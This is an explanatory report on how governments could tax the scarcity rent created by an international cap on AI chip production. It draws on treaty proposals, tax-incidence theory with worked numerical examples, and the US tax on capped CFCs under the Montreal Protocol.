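# Taxing the scarcity rents of capped AI chips to pay for compensation and treaty compliance

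## What is the scarcity rent on a capped AI chip, and why would anyone tax it?

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors for training and running large AI models in data centres. Governments worried about the pace of AI development could agree to cap the number of AI chips the world may produce each year. If the cap is tight enough, buyers bid against one another for the limited supply and push the price well above the cost of production. The scarcity rent is the gap between price and production cost caused by the cap. Nobody has to work harder or invest more to earn it, and unless a government collects it, it goes to whoever holds the right to make or sell the chips.

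A tax on this rent would fund efforts to make the cap hold. The money would compensate states and industries that lose from the cap, help keep states in the agreement, and pay for inspections. No such cap or fund exists. The economics here comes from general price theory and older cases of capped goods. Only the facts about who makes AI chips and what people have proposed to limit come from sources about AI.

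### Who makes the chips

AI chip production would be easier to cap than most industries because so few firms can do the work. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, outlines the supply chain in its notes to a draft treaty. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which serve as the main processors in AI chips. Most AI chips come from a single family of TSMC production processes that probably only two or three plants can run. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. The outline is slightly simplified, since Google also designs AI accelerators and Huawei builds them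 in China.

Nvidia is American, ASML is Dutch, and the large memory makers are South Korean and American. These countries and Taiwan are producing states, because each hosts an essential step in making the chips. Nearly every other country is a non-producing state and has to buy its chips. Under a cap with no charge, buyers worldwide would pay the higher price, and most of the rent would end up in a handful of producing states.

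Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot easily sign treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest something similar for chips, but a tax on TSMC's output would be much harder to arrange this way than inspections.

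### What existing proposals would limit, and who would pay

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed an agreement in November 2025. It would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. That limit is slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval, and any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. New chips would be tracked from the factory onwards so that none escapes monitoring. Broadly, the agreement would limit what people may do with chips without capping the number of chips.

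Scher and colleagues write little about money. Members of the agreement's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the regular budget through assessed contributions on a scale they set themselves. In a note on American law, Scher and colleagues write that the US government could use eminent domain to bring privately owned chips into monitored sites if it paid the owners appropriate compensation. This would help American chip owners, but not foreign governments that lose access to chips or manufacturers that lose sales, and the note names no source for the payments. For reluctant states, they suggest other inducements, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if those fail.

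If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shares that agreement's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and much of its wording, but under it all the parties pay for the new agency. Their contributions follow a scale derived from the one the United Nations uses for its budget, with a floor and a ceiling. States may add voluntary contributions for safety research and for helping members build up their capacities.

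This draft also comes closest to limiting production. The agency would monitor chip factories from fabrication through testing and packaging, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* describe a ban on all new AI chips as another approach if monitoring and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. The draft lets production continue because the chips have large benefits in permitted uses. It presumes approval when parties seek to buy chips and denial when non-parties do. The notes describe the right to make and hold chips as a positive incentive to join, which amounts to a side payment in kind.

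Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty around what they call a global compute cap. It limits the computation used to develop any one AI system, but not the number of chips the world may make. The limit again starts at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21 upwards. States would report their large concentrations of advanced hardware and negotiate in good faith towards an enforcement agency, for which the text provides no budget. They would also collaborate on measures to spread the benefits of safe AI globally. This is the closest the treaty comes to redistribution, but it specifies no amount or mechanism.

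In *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes building the limits into the chips themselves. Chips would connect only to others on an approved list, which caps the size of a cluster. They could also be metered, so that a chip performs a licensed amount of training or inference (the running of a finished model) and then needs fresh permission. In this account the licence serves as an off-switch and has no price. A regulator could presumably charge for it, which would make it more like a permit that companies buy.

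None of the four proposals sets out a scheme funded by the rent from scarce chips. The question hardly arises in them because a ban on large training runs removes one of the uses people want chips for, which lowers demand and prices. A scarcity rent requires limited supply while demand stays high. The annotated draft's rule shutting unmonitored factories could create one unintentionally, because the factories still running would be selling during a chip shortage. Under the draft's budget clause, the sellers would keep that gain.

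### The politics in 2026

Nobody with power over the chip supply is asking for a cap on it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay or its direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He allowed that guardrails were possible, but he blamed "negative forces" for raising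 dangers that would not happen and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). That same weekend, China's president, Xi Jinping, was promoting a China-led network for open-source AI (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). On 29 September, Trump vowed never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and that day he and company leaders signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Even the proposal he rejected included no limit on chip production. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

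### The rent in numbers

Suppose the world market for AI chips follows a simple rule. The price of a chip, in thousands of dollars, is

P = 100 − Q,

where Q is the number of chips sold in a year, in hundreds of thousands. The rule ranks buyers by what a chip is worth to them. The keenest would pay nearly $100,000, and each further hundred thousand chips finds buyers only if the price drops by another $1,000. Every chip costs $20,000 to make, however many the factories turn out. These are invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic, and real chip revenues are a separate matter. They are not wildly off in scale: Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each.

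With no cap and many competing sellers, firms keep adding output as long as a chip sells for more than it costs to make. They stop when the price, 100 − Q, equals the cost, 20, so Q is 80. The world gets 8 million chips at $20,000 each, and there is no rent.

Now governments agree on a cap of 3 million chips a year, so Q is 30. The price rises to $70,000, because at any lower price buyers would want more than 3 million chips. Each chip still costs $20,000 to make. The remaining $50,000 is scarcity rent, which totals $150 billion a year across 3 million chips.

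Buyers lose more than the rent. Their gain from buying chips is the difference between what the chips are worth to them and what they pay, added up over all buyers. Without the cap, that gain is the area of a triangle, half of 80 times 80, or $320 billion a year in these units. With the cap, it shrinks to half of 30 times 30, or $45 billion, so buyers are $275 billion a year worse off. Of that loss, $150 billion is the rent, which is transferred to others. The other $125 billion is the value, over and above cost, of the 5 million chips that nobody may now make, and no tax can recover it. A fund that captured all of the rent would therefore still not fully compensate chip buyers, and the case for the cap has to rest on the dangers it averts.

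### Scarcity rent and monopoly rent

The example so far has assumed competing sellers, which does not fit the AI chip industry well, because one firm designs most of the chips and another fabricates nearly all of them. A firm with market power restricts output and charges more than cost even without a treaty. Monopoly rent is the part of the gap between price and cost that comes from this power and would exist without a cap.

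In the extreme case, a single seller faces the same buyers. Its profit is (80 − Q) times Q, which is largest at Q = 40, so it makes 4 million chips and sells them at $60,000 each.

| | Chips a year | Price | Price minus cost | Total gap a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers, no cap | 8 million | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Single seller, no cap | 4 million | $60,000 | $40,000 | $160 billion |
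| Cap of 3 million chips | 3 million | $70,000 | $50,000 | $150 billion |

The capped price is the same whether chip makers compete or there is only one, but the source of the $50,000 gap differs. If they compete, the whole gap is scarcity rent. If there is one seller, $40,000 of it is monopoly rent that the firm was already earning, and the cap adds only $10,000 a chip, or $30 billion in all. The cap also leaves the single seller with $150 billion instead of $160 billion. So competing chip makers might lobby for a cap if they could keep the rent, while a monopolist would oppose it even if the rent were untaxed. A looser cap of, say, 5 million chips would create no scarcity rent under a single seller, who would still make only 4 million.

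The real chip industry is somewhere between these cases, with several firms holding market power at successive steps of production. A government that took the whole $50,000 might therefore be collecting mostly profits that firms already made before the cap. It may have good reasons to do that, but the firms and their home states would consider it expropriation, even if others saw it as recovering a windfall.

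### Collecting and spending it

If governments don't collect the rent, it goes to whoever gets a chip for less than its market price. If governments give chip makers quotas for free, the makers' shareholders receive the rent. But if a maker keeps its list price at $20,000, perhaps to stay on good terms with its largest customers, the customers served first get the $50,000, either by reselling the chips or by using them.

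Either way, an agreement between governments would have created the money, and most of the states that agreed would receive none of it. That is the main argument for a charge. The charge also need not reduce output any further than the cap already has. In the example, a seller who hands over $50,000 of a $70,000 price still covers the cost of production, so the number of chips need not fall below 3 million.

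Governments could collect the rent through an excise tax, set at a fixed sum per chip of up to $50,000 in the example. They could auction permits to produce or sell one chip each, and bidding would push the price of a permit towards the same $50,000. Or they could impose a levy on the revenue or profits of the few firms in the supply chain.

Part of the money could compensate states and industries that the cap leaves poorer, including non-producing states that pay more for chips. Part could fund compliance payments, which give states a financial reason to join and obey, much as the Multilateral Fund covers developing countries' extra costs under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The rest could fund verification, including the inspectors and chip registers that any cap would depend on. Under both treaty drafts that have a budget clause, member governments would pay for verification.

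## Who would bear a tax on chips whose output is fixed?

A company that owes a tax can often pass the burden on to others. A shop that owes a new tax on cigarettes, for example, can raise its prices and recover most of the money from smokers. Economists call the way the burden is finally divided the incidence of the tax. For AI chips, incidence determines whether a tax would collect the scarcity rent or raise the price for buyers, who already pay $70,000 for a chip that costs $20,000 to make. No source measures the incidence of a tax on capped AI chips, so the answer has to come from general tax theory and other markets with fixed supply.

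### How buyers and sellers split a tax

Fleeming Jenkin, a Victorian engineer, worked out the basic rules in 1871–72, and Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, restate them in modern form. Let p be the price buyers pay, including a tax of t on each unit, so that sellers keep p − t. The market clears when the quantity buyers demand at p equals the quantity sellers supply at p − t:

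D(p) = S(p − t).

The equation is the same whether the buyer or the seller sends in the money, so in principle that choice makes no difference to who bears the tax. What matters is the pass-through rate, ρ, which is the rise in the buyer's price for each extra dollar of tax:

ρ = 1 / (1 + εD/εS).

Here εD is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent, and εS is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the quantity offered for sale rises in response to the same increase. When sellers compete, buyers bear a share ρ of a small tax and sellers bear the rest. The side that responds less to price bears the larger share.

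Without a cap, competing chip makers in the running example will supply any number of chips at $20,000 each, so supply is infinitely elastic and ρ is 1. A tax of $10,000 per chip raises the price to $30,000, sales fall from 8 million chips to 7 million, and buyers bear the whole tax. People who expect a chip tax to raise chip prices are probably thinking of a case like this.

### What changes under a binding cap

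Under the cap of 3 million, makers cannot supply more chips at any price. The elasticity of supply is therefore zero, which makes ρ zero. Suppose sellers tried to add a $10,000 tax to the $70,000 price. Buyers would want only 2 million chips at $80,000, leaving a third of the permitted output unsold. Competing sellers would then cut their prices until they were back at $70,000. They would accept that price as long as it covered production cost plus tax, which it does for any tax up to $50,000.

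The price under the cap, in thousands of dollars, is therefore 70 or 20 + t, whichever is larger. A permit to make one chip is worth 50 − t while the tax is below 50, and nothing once the tax reaches 50. A tax of $60,000 exceeds the rent, so a chip has to sell for at least $80,000, buyers take 2 million, and the cap no longer binds. Revenue falls from $150 billion at a tax of $50,000 to $120 billion at $60,000.

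Macmillan's economics textbook page *Effect of a Quota on the Market for Taxi Rides* makes the same point with a city that licenses only 8 million rides. Passengers pay $6 a ride, drivers would have supplied those rides for $4, and the licence holders earn the $2 difference. Another Macmillan page describes a sales quota as an excise tax whose revenue goes to licence holders instead of the government. In the chip example, a $50,000 tax without a cap would also produce 3 million chips at $70,000, so adding the tax to the cap changes only who gets the $50,000.

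The tax falls on whoever holds the permits when it is introduced. If governments gave the permits to chip makers for free, the makers' shareholders lose. If governments auction them, bidders subtract any tax they expect, so a $20,000 tax per chip lowers the winning bid from $50,000 to $30,000 and total government revenue stays the same. If the tax comes as a surprise after the auction, winners who paid $50,000 for each permit would still make the chips, because they can't get that money back, but they would lose $20,000 on each one.

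Salgado and Chávez (2015), in *Using Taxes to Deter Illegal Fishing in ITQ systems*, reach the same conclusion for tradable fishing quotas. Because the supply of quota is fixed, a tax on the price of processed fish falls entirely on quota owners and causes no loss of efficiency. But quotas fix the catch only if fishers obey them. In the paper's simulation of Chile's red shrimp fishery, violations could exceed the whole permitted catch without a tax. A 7 percent tax on exports could eliminate violations by lowering demand and paying for inspections, and the price of a quota could rise by 19 percent because fishers could no longer do without one. A chip cap would have the same weakness if some factories were undeclared, because supply would not really be fixed and the makers who paid the tax would be competing with some who did not.

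### When only one country taxes

Ricardo Hausmann, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Tax Russian Oil* (2022), applied this reasoning to Russian oil. He argued that producers who cannot easily cut output or find other customers bear a tax themselves, so buyers need not fear a higher price. Whether sellers can find other customers matters a good deal for chips. Bergstrom (1982), in *On Capturing Oil Rents with a National Excise Tax*, argued that a permanent worldwide sales tax on oil would fall entirely on suppliers because the amount in the ground is fixed. Supply to any one country is more elastic because sellers can ship elsewhere, and the size of the difference depends partly on that country's share of world output.

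Suppose one country accounts for half of chip demand at every price, and it alone taxes its buyers $20,000 a chip. Sellers divert chips abroad until they earn the same everywhere. Buyers in the taxing country then pay $80,000 including the tax, and buyers elsewhere pay $60,000. World output is still 3 million chips, but the taxing country gets 1 million instead of 1.5 million. Its buyers bear half of the tax on each chip they buy. Sellers earn $10,000 less on every chip in the world, including those they ship to countries with no tax, and foreign buyers pay $10,000 less per chip. A tax at the point of production, or one that all members charge at the same rate, avoids this diversion.

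Bergstrom's calculation does not apply directly to a dominant seller. Rubio (2004), in *On Capturing Oil Rents with a National Excise Tax Revisited*, found that when the seller is a monopolist, the results depend on the strategies available to the importing governments and on whether the monopolist sets the price or the rate of extraction.

### Evidence from markets with fixed supply

Few people have measured pass-through under a legal cap, and the closest careful study looks at a physical limit. *Fuel Tax Incidence and Supply Conditions* (Marion and Muehlegger, 2011) examines how American state fuel taxes affect pump prices. When refineries were running above 95 percent of capacity, only half of the state diesel tax was passed on to consumers. Pass-through was also 22 percentage points lower in a state that used two blends of gasoline than in a state that used one, which is consistent with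 suppliers bearing more of a tax when supply is constrained.

Pass-through of half the tax is still well above the zero that textbook theory predicts when supply is fixed. A refinery at full capacity can sell its diesel in another state or for untaxed uses such as heating, so the supply to one state's drivers is never entirely fixed. Gasoline fits the theory less well, because its taxes passed through in full however close refineries were to capacity. The study supports the direction of the argument for diesel, but gives little reason to expect zero pass-through from any real tax.

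Since 1990, Singapore has capped car registrations by requiring a Certificate of Entitlement for each car, a permit that the government auctions in limited numbers. Koh (2004), in *Congestion Control and Vehicle Ownership Restriction*, points out that dealers typically bid on their customers' behalf, which in effect makes the scheme a quota on the industry's sales. If the theory holds, a higher tax on cars should lower permit bids and leave the total cost of a car roughly unchanged.

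In February 2026 Singapore cut the refund of registration tax that owners receive when they take a car off the road. The Ministry of Transport's *Preferential Additional Registration Fee (PARF) rebate* explains that the maximum refund fell from S$60,000 to S$30,000, effective at once so that bidders would not rush to market. For new buyers this amounted to a tax rise. Jeffrey Siow defended the timing for the government, arguing that a surge of bidders trying to beat the change could have caused unfair price spikes, according to The Online Citizen's *PARF rebate cuts unlikely to impact COE renewal behaviour, says Jeffrey Siow* (2026). The theory predicts such a spike, because a permit that still came with the larger refund would be worth more to a bidder.

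Siow's argument is a prediction, though, and the effect of the cut on permit bids would be hard to isolate because permit prices move a lot for other reasons. The three-month average permit price for larger cars fell by 21 percent in the year to November 2024, according to figures in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Chee Hong Tat to Parliamentary Questions* (Chee, 2024). The government was issuing more permits over that period.

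Members of parliament had asked Chee about the reverse case, whether rebates of up to S$40,000 on electric cars led to higher permit bids. Chee disputed this, arguing that the rebates steer people towards electric cars without adding to the number who want a car, and that a dealer who bid more would lose profit. The second argument is weak, because a rebate lets a dealer bid more without losing profit, and competition from rivals with the same rebate would push dealers to do so. Chee offered no measurement either way.

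Airlines at full airports are in a similar position, because the number of landing slots is fixed. ACI Europe, which represents airports, argues that airlines earning scarcity rents do not pass changes in airport charges on to passengers. Airports have an interest in that conclusion because they would like to be free to charge more, but the theory implies it too.

### A dominant seller

Unlike competing sellers, who take the market price as given, a single seller chooses it. In the running example, the cap limits a single seller to 3 million chips when it would otherwise make 4 million, and leaves it with the same $50,000 margin per chip as competing makers. It would still make 3 million chips under a tax of up to $20,000 per chip, but a $50,000 tax would lead it to make fewer.

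A permit allows a company to make a chip but does not oblige it to. Whether a single seller uses all its permits depends on its marginal revenue, which is the income from one more chip after allowing for the lower price on all the others. Selling 2.9 million chips at $71,000 brings in $205.9 billion, while selling 3 million at $70,000 brings in $210 billion. The last 100,000 chips add only $4.1 billion, or about $41,000 each, even though buyers pay $70,000 for each one. In the notation of the example, revenue is (100 − Q)Q and marginal revenue is 100 − 2Q, which is exactly 40 at the cap, or $40,000. Making a chip costs $20,000, so the seller earns more by leaving some permits unused once the tax exceeds the remaining $20,000.

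It then picks the output at which marginal revenue equals cost plus tax, 100 − 2Q = 20 + t. This gives a price of 60 + t/2, so a tax of $30,000 cuts output to 2.5 million chips and raises the price to $75,000.

| Tax per chip | Competing sellers: output, price | Revenue | Single seller: output, price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 3 million, $70,000 | $60 billion | 3 million, $70,000 | $60 billion |
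| $30,000 | 3 million, $70,000 | $90 billion | 2.5 million, $75,000 | $75 billion |
| $40,000 | 3 million, $70,000 | $120 billion | 2 million, $80,000 | $80 billion |
| $50,000 | 3 million, $70,000 | $150 billion | 1.5 million, $85,000 | $75 billion |
| $60,000 | 2 million, $80,000 | $120 billion | 1 million, $90,000 | $60 billion |

A per-chip tax can raise at most $80 billion from a single seller, and raising that much cuts output to two-thirds of the permitted level. Increasing the tax from $20,000 to $30,000 brings in an extra $15 billion but costs the seller $27.5 billion and buyers nearly $14 billion. This matches a general result from Weyl and Fabinger: a monopolist bears all of a small tax, and buyers bear an additional burden proportional to the pass-through rate. In this example, the rate is zero for taxes up to $20,000 and one half above that.

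Someone who wants fewer chips in the world might be happy with 2.5 million, but a lower cap would achieve that openly instead of letting the seller decide how far output falls.

With a few rival sellers, the largest tax that leaves output unchanged falls between those for monopoly and perfect competition. Weyl and Fabinger use a conduct parameter, θ, which is 0 under perfect competition, 1 under monopoly, and 1/n for n identical firms that each choose their own output. Under the 3 million cap, the largest safe tax is 50 − 30θ, in thousands of dollars. If sellers hold equal shares of the permits, that is $35,000 with two sellers and $40,000 with three. A government would have to guess θ before it set the tax, and if it assumed too much competition, it would set the tax too high and output would fall.

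### Why a tax on pure profit is different

Pure profit is what remains of revenue after all costs, including a normal return on the money investors put in. If the government takes 60 percent of it, the seller keeps 40 percent, and the output that maximizes total profit also maximizes the seller's share. So the single seller still makes 3 million chips and charges $70,000 for each. It earns a pure profit of $150 billion before tax and pays $90 billion of that in tax, more than any per-chip tax could have raised from it.

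The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* uses the same logic to suggest a surtax on oil producers' corporate income. Such a tax has little if any effect on price and output in the short run, because it does not change the cost of producing another barrel.

The words "in the short run" matter for chips because a designer spends years on engineering before it sells anything, and a large part of its margin pays for that work. If the tax treats the whole margin as profit, companies have less reason to design the next chip. The tax authority also has to know the firm's costs. Salgado and Chávez prefer a tax on the final product partly because fishery regulators usually cannot observe fishing firms' costs. Large chip companies publish accounts, but they operate in many countries and have some freedom over where they report their profits.

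### When the seller charges less than buyers would pay

A chip maker that holds its price down for goodwill shares the rent with its customers, which changes who bears a tax. If it charges $50,000 for a chip worth $70,000 and rations its 3 million chips among favoured customers, it earns $30,000 a chip in rent and the customers get the other $20,000.

Suppose the government adds a tax of $15,000. The maker can raise its price to $65,000 without losing sales, because its customers still get a bargain. If it does, they bear the entire tax. If the tax is $30,000, the maker can pass on $20,000 before the price reaches $70,000, and has to absorb the other $10,000 if it faces competition. A maker that values goodwill might pass on less, so these amounts are only upper limits on what customers would bear.

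Even if chip prices jumped after the tax, the theory would probably still hold and users of AI would probably be no worse off. The same number of chips would provide the same amount of computing, and a cloud company that rents out its chips would already have been charging what its customers would pay. The higher chip price would reduce the cloud company's windfall. Users would lose only if the company had been passing on the savings from the earlier, lower chip price. Output would be a better test than price of whether the tax was too high.

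### Who gets the rent along the supply chain

So far we have assumed that one seller makes the whole chip. In fact, a designer, a foundry (the factory that fabricates chips for other companies) and a memory maker all contribute before a cloud company buys it. The $50,000 has to be divided among them, and the law does not determine their shares by choosing who holds the permit.

Suppose the designer holds the permits but only one foundry can make its chips. Neither earns anything without the other, so they bargain over the $50,000. If they split it evenly, a $20,000 tax leaves each with $15,000 instead of $25,000, whichever of them pays it, because the foundry's price adjusts. Memory makers that compete with one another just cover their costs, so a tax on them would raise the price of memory and fall on the same two companies.

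Existing contracts can change who bears the tax. If the foundry's price is fixed for the next two years, a $20,000 tax on the designer cuts the designer's share from $25,000 to $5,000 and costs the foundry nothing until the contract ends. A $30,000 tax would leave the designer losing $5,000 on every chip. It would have to renegotiate or stop production, even though the whole chain would still have $20,000 a chip to share.

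Evasion is another reason the point of collection can matter. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, in *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, studied American diesel taxes, which states collect at different levels of the supply chain. They note that Jenkin's neutrality rule can fail when some firms can evade more easily than others. With chips, a percentage tax would be easier to avoid than a fixed sum. If a government taxed the foundry's revenue, the foundry could charge the designer less for each chip and take its share of the rent another way, such as through an engineering fee. Google designs AI accelerators for its own data centres, so for many of its chips there is no final sale to tax.

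A government could also tax further down the chain, where companies sell the work that chips do. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), the only AI-specific treatment of incidence here, models countries that import AI agents' work. It shows that a percentage tax on agents can fall partly on the supplier, by lowering the price it keeps. The calculation holds fixed both the quantity and the customer's fallback without the agent. In the wider economy, wages and spending would also shift, so the result is only suggestive for chips.

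Market power at several stages of production can shrink the rent even without a tax. Weyl and Fabinger note that θ typically exceeds 1 when firms separately set prices for goods that buyers need together. If the designer and the foundry each added a markup without coordinating, output in the running example would be about 2.7 million chips, priced at $73,000 each. The cap of 3 million would then not bind, so there would be no scarcity rent and even a small tax per chip would reduce output. Long-term contracts that set quantities as well as prices would avoid this, and companies that depend on each other so heavily have good reason to sign them.

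Governments can make the same mistake as the two companies. Suppose makers compete, and the United States taxes the designer $30,000 a chip while Taiwan taxes the foundry $30,000 a chip. Each tax is less than the $50,000 rent, but together they exceed it. Output falls to 2 million chips, and each government collects $60 billion. If they had agreed on $25,000 each, output would have stayed at 3 million and each would have collected $75 billion.

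## What happened when the United States taxed the windfall from capped CFCs?

The closest precedent for taxing capped AI chips is a US tax on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, and for cleaning electronics. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to hold production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 80% and later 50% of those levels. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 instead of stopping at 50%.

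### Free quotas

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the treaty into effect in August 1988. It gave existing makers free quotas to produce CFCs, in proportion to their 1986 output. In *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*, Hembra (1989) of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, told Congress that EPA preferred quotas because they limited supply directly and were clearly lawful. Quotas were also easy to run, since the country had only seven makers of CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

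EPA officials estimated that, with free quotas, those few companies could gain $7.2 billion in added profits as the cuts pushed up prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. They also worried that the companies would delay substitutes, because a good substitute would end the shortage that made CFCs profitable.

Du Pont, the world's largest CFC producer, replied that it expected no windfall and that a charge would only slow the development of alternatives. The argument about alternatives is weak if the charge takes only the windfall, because companies develop substitutes to profit from selling them, and a charge on CFCs makes substitutes easier to sell. EPA's worry about delay was probably overstated too. A maker that held back its substitute risked losing customers to a rival that sold one, and Du Pont had already announced that it would stop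 making CFCs.

### Why EPA could not simply charge for the quotas

EPA considered two ways to recover the windfall. It could keep the free quotas and charge their holders a fee, or it could auction the rights to any interested party. In its budget for 1990, the administration counted on $0.4 billion from charging market value for the rights. But no statute expressly allowed EPA to do either, and Hembra warned that both would probably be challenged in court.

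Federal agencies may charge a company for a service they provide to it. But in 1974 the Supreme Court rejected a fee of 30 cents per subscriber that the broadcasting regulator had set to recover its whole cost of supervising cable television. The Court ruled that such a fee had to reflect the value of a benefit to the company paying it. Several lower courts then held that the fee could not exceed the agency's cost of providing the benefit. Handing out quotas cost EPA very little, so a fee limited to that cost would have left most of the windfall with the CFC makers. EPA could have argued that each quota went to a known company and had a measurable value, but no court had ruled on a fee based on windfall profits.

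EPA might have had a better chance of defending the charge as a regulatory fee, meaning one that serves a regulation's purpose. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld licence fees that the president had imposed on oil imports under a broadly worded trade law, and the Clean Air Act gave EPA similarly broad powers to protect the stratosphere. But EPA had already declared its quotas sufficient to meet the treaty, so a court might have concluded that the fee's main purpose was to raise money, which would make it a tax. Three weeks before Hembra testified, the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress could let agencies levy taxes if it gave them clear guidelines, but Congress had given EPA none for CFCs.

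An auction was riskier still, because GAO's lawyers knew of no court decision on auctioning the right to go on making a product, though the government regularly auctioned its own timber and oil leases. If a court struck down the auction, the quotas it had assigned would be in doubt, and the United States could end up violating the treaty. Hembra advised Congress to pass a law if it wanted the windfall, and suggested that it might set aside some of the money for research into substitutes.

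### The tax that Congress passed

Congress passed an excise tax on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989, effective from 1 January 1990. Boroshok explains how it worked in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, an article in the tax authorities' statistical bulletin. The tax on a pound of a chemical was a base rate, initially $1.37, multiplied by a factor for how much ozone the chemical destroys. The factor was 1 for CFC-12, the gas in most car air conditioners, and 0.8 for CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics. Congress made exceptions to lower some charges. Halon-1301 had a factor of 10, which would have meant a tax of $33.50 a pound in 1993, but its users paid about 25 cents. Firefighters had no good substitute for halons at the time.

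Congress also covered the obvious ways around the tax:

- Importers paid on the chemicals inside a product and on those used to make it. The IRS (1990), the federal tax agency, published a table of standard amounts. It counted an imported computer worth more than $100,000 as 27.67 pounds of CFC-113, which works out at about $30 in tax. An importer with evidence of lower use could pay less.
- Whenever the rate rose, dealers and manufacturers paid the increase on the stocks they already held. Otherwise they could have saved money by stocking up the previous December.
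- Recycled chemicals were exempt, which gave users a reason to recover old refrigerant.
- Limited exports were exempt too, partly to keep cheap supplies flowing to countries outside the treaty. Without them, those countries might have built CFC factories of their own.

In 1992 Congress doubled the base rate for 1993 and scheduled further rises. The revenue figures below come from Boroshok's two articles on the tax, except the 1990 figure, which comes from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), an American research group. The last column gives the production limits that the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments set for most CFCs, as listed in Garrett and Winner's *Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (1992).

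| Year | Base rate per pound | Revenue | Permitted production, share of 1986 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.37 | $360 million | 100% (treaty limit) |
| 1992 | $1.67 | $580 million | 80% |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757 million | 75% |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $612 million | 65%, later tightened |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515 million | 50%, later tightened |

Revenue peaked in 1993. After that, sales of the chemicals fell faster than the tax rate rose, as expected when a government taxes something it is phasing out. The first year's revenue was close to the $0.4 billion that the administration had hoped to raise by selling production rights.

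All the money went into the general fund of the US Treasury. Congress did not take up GAO's suggestion about research. It tied most other environmental excise taxes to particular purposes, such as cleaning up hazardous waste, but it did not restrict how the government spent the revenue from this one. It also reserved none of the money for the Multilateral Fund, which the treaty's members set up in 1990.

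### Did the tax or the cap reduce production?

Boroshok reports two views of the tax. One is that it raised prices so much that Americans used less of the chemicals than the treaty allowed. The other is that it took a windfall that producers would have earned from the production limits. If sellers compete, both can't be true at the same time, because a tax pushes sales below the cap only once it exceeds the scarcity rent.

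American production fell faster than the treaty required, but that alone is little evidence of the tax's effect, because the limits in the 1990 amendments were stricter than the original treaty's. The United States would have beaten the treaty by obeying its own law, with or without a tax. The tax made a difference only if companies used less than American law permitted.

In 1993, US companies probably produced fewer CFCs than the limit allowed. The White House's *Stratospheric Ozone*, a chapter of a government environmental report, puts the peak of US CFC production at nearly 400,000 tonnes in 1987. According to Hembra, output of the two main CFCs had grown by 11 and 14 percent since 1986, so the 1986 level was probably around 350,000 tonnes. The limit for 1993 was three-quarters of that, or roughly 260,000 tonnes. Companies paid tax that year on 375 million pounds of chemicals sold or used,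 about 170,000 tonnes, including solvents that are not CFCs. The tax did not cover most exports, chemicals that factories turned into other chemicals, or stock that makers had yet to sell. These untaxed chemicals would have to add up to 90,000 tonnes for the limit to have been binding.

The 1990 figures support the same conclusion, though less reliably. At $1.37 a pound, $360 million in revenue corresponds to about 119,000 tonnes, weighted by ozone damage. Late payments and lightly taxed uses such as insulating foam would add to that. But even double the amount would be only about two-thirds of the 1986 level, and the treaty allowed the full 1986 level. ILSR's revenue figures call for some caution, since it gives over $1 billion for 1994, far above the $612 million in the tax statistics.

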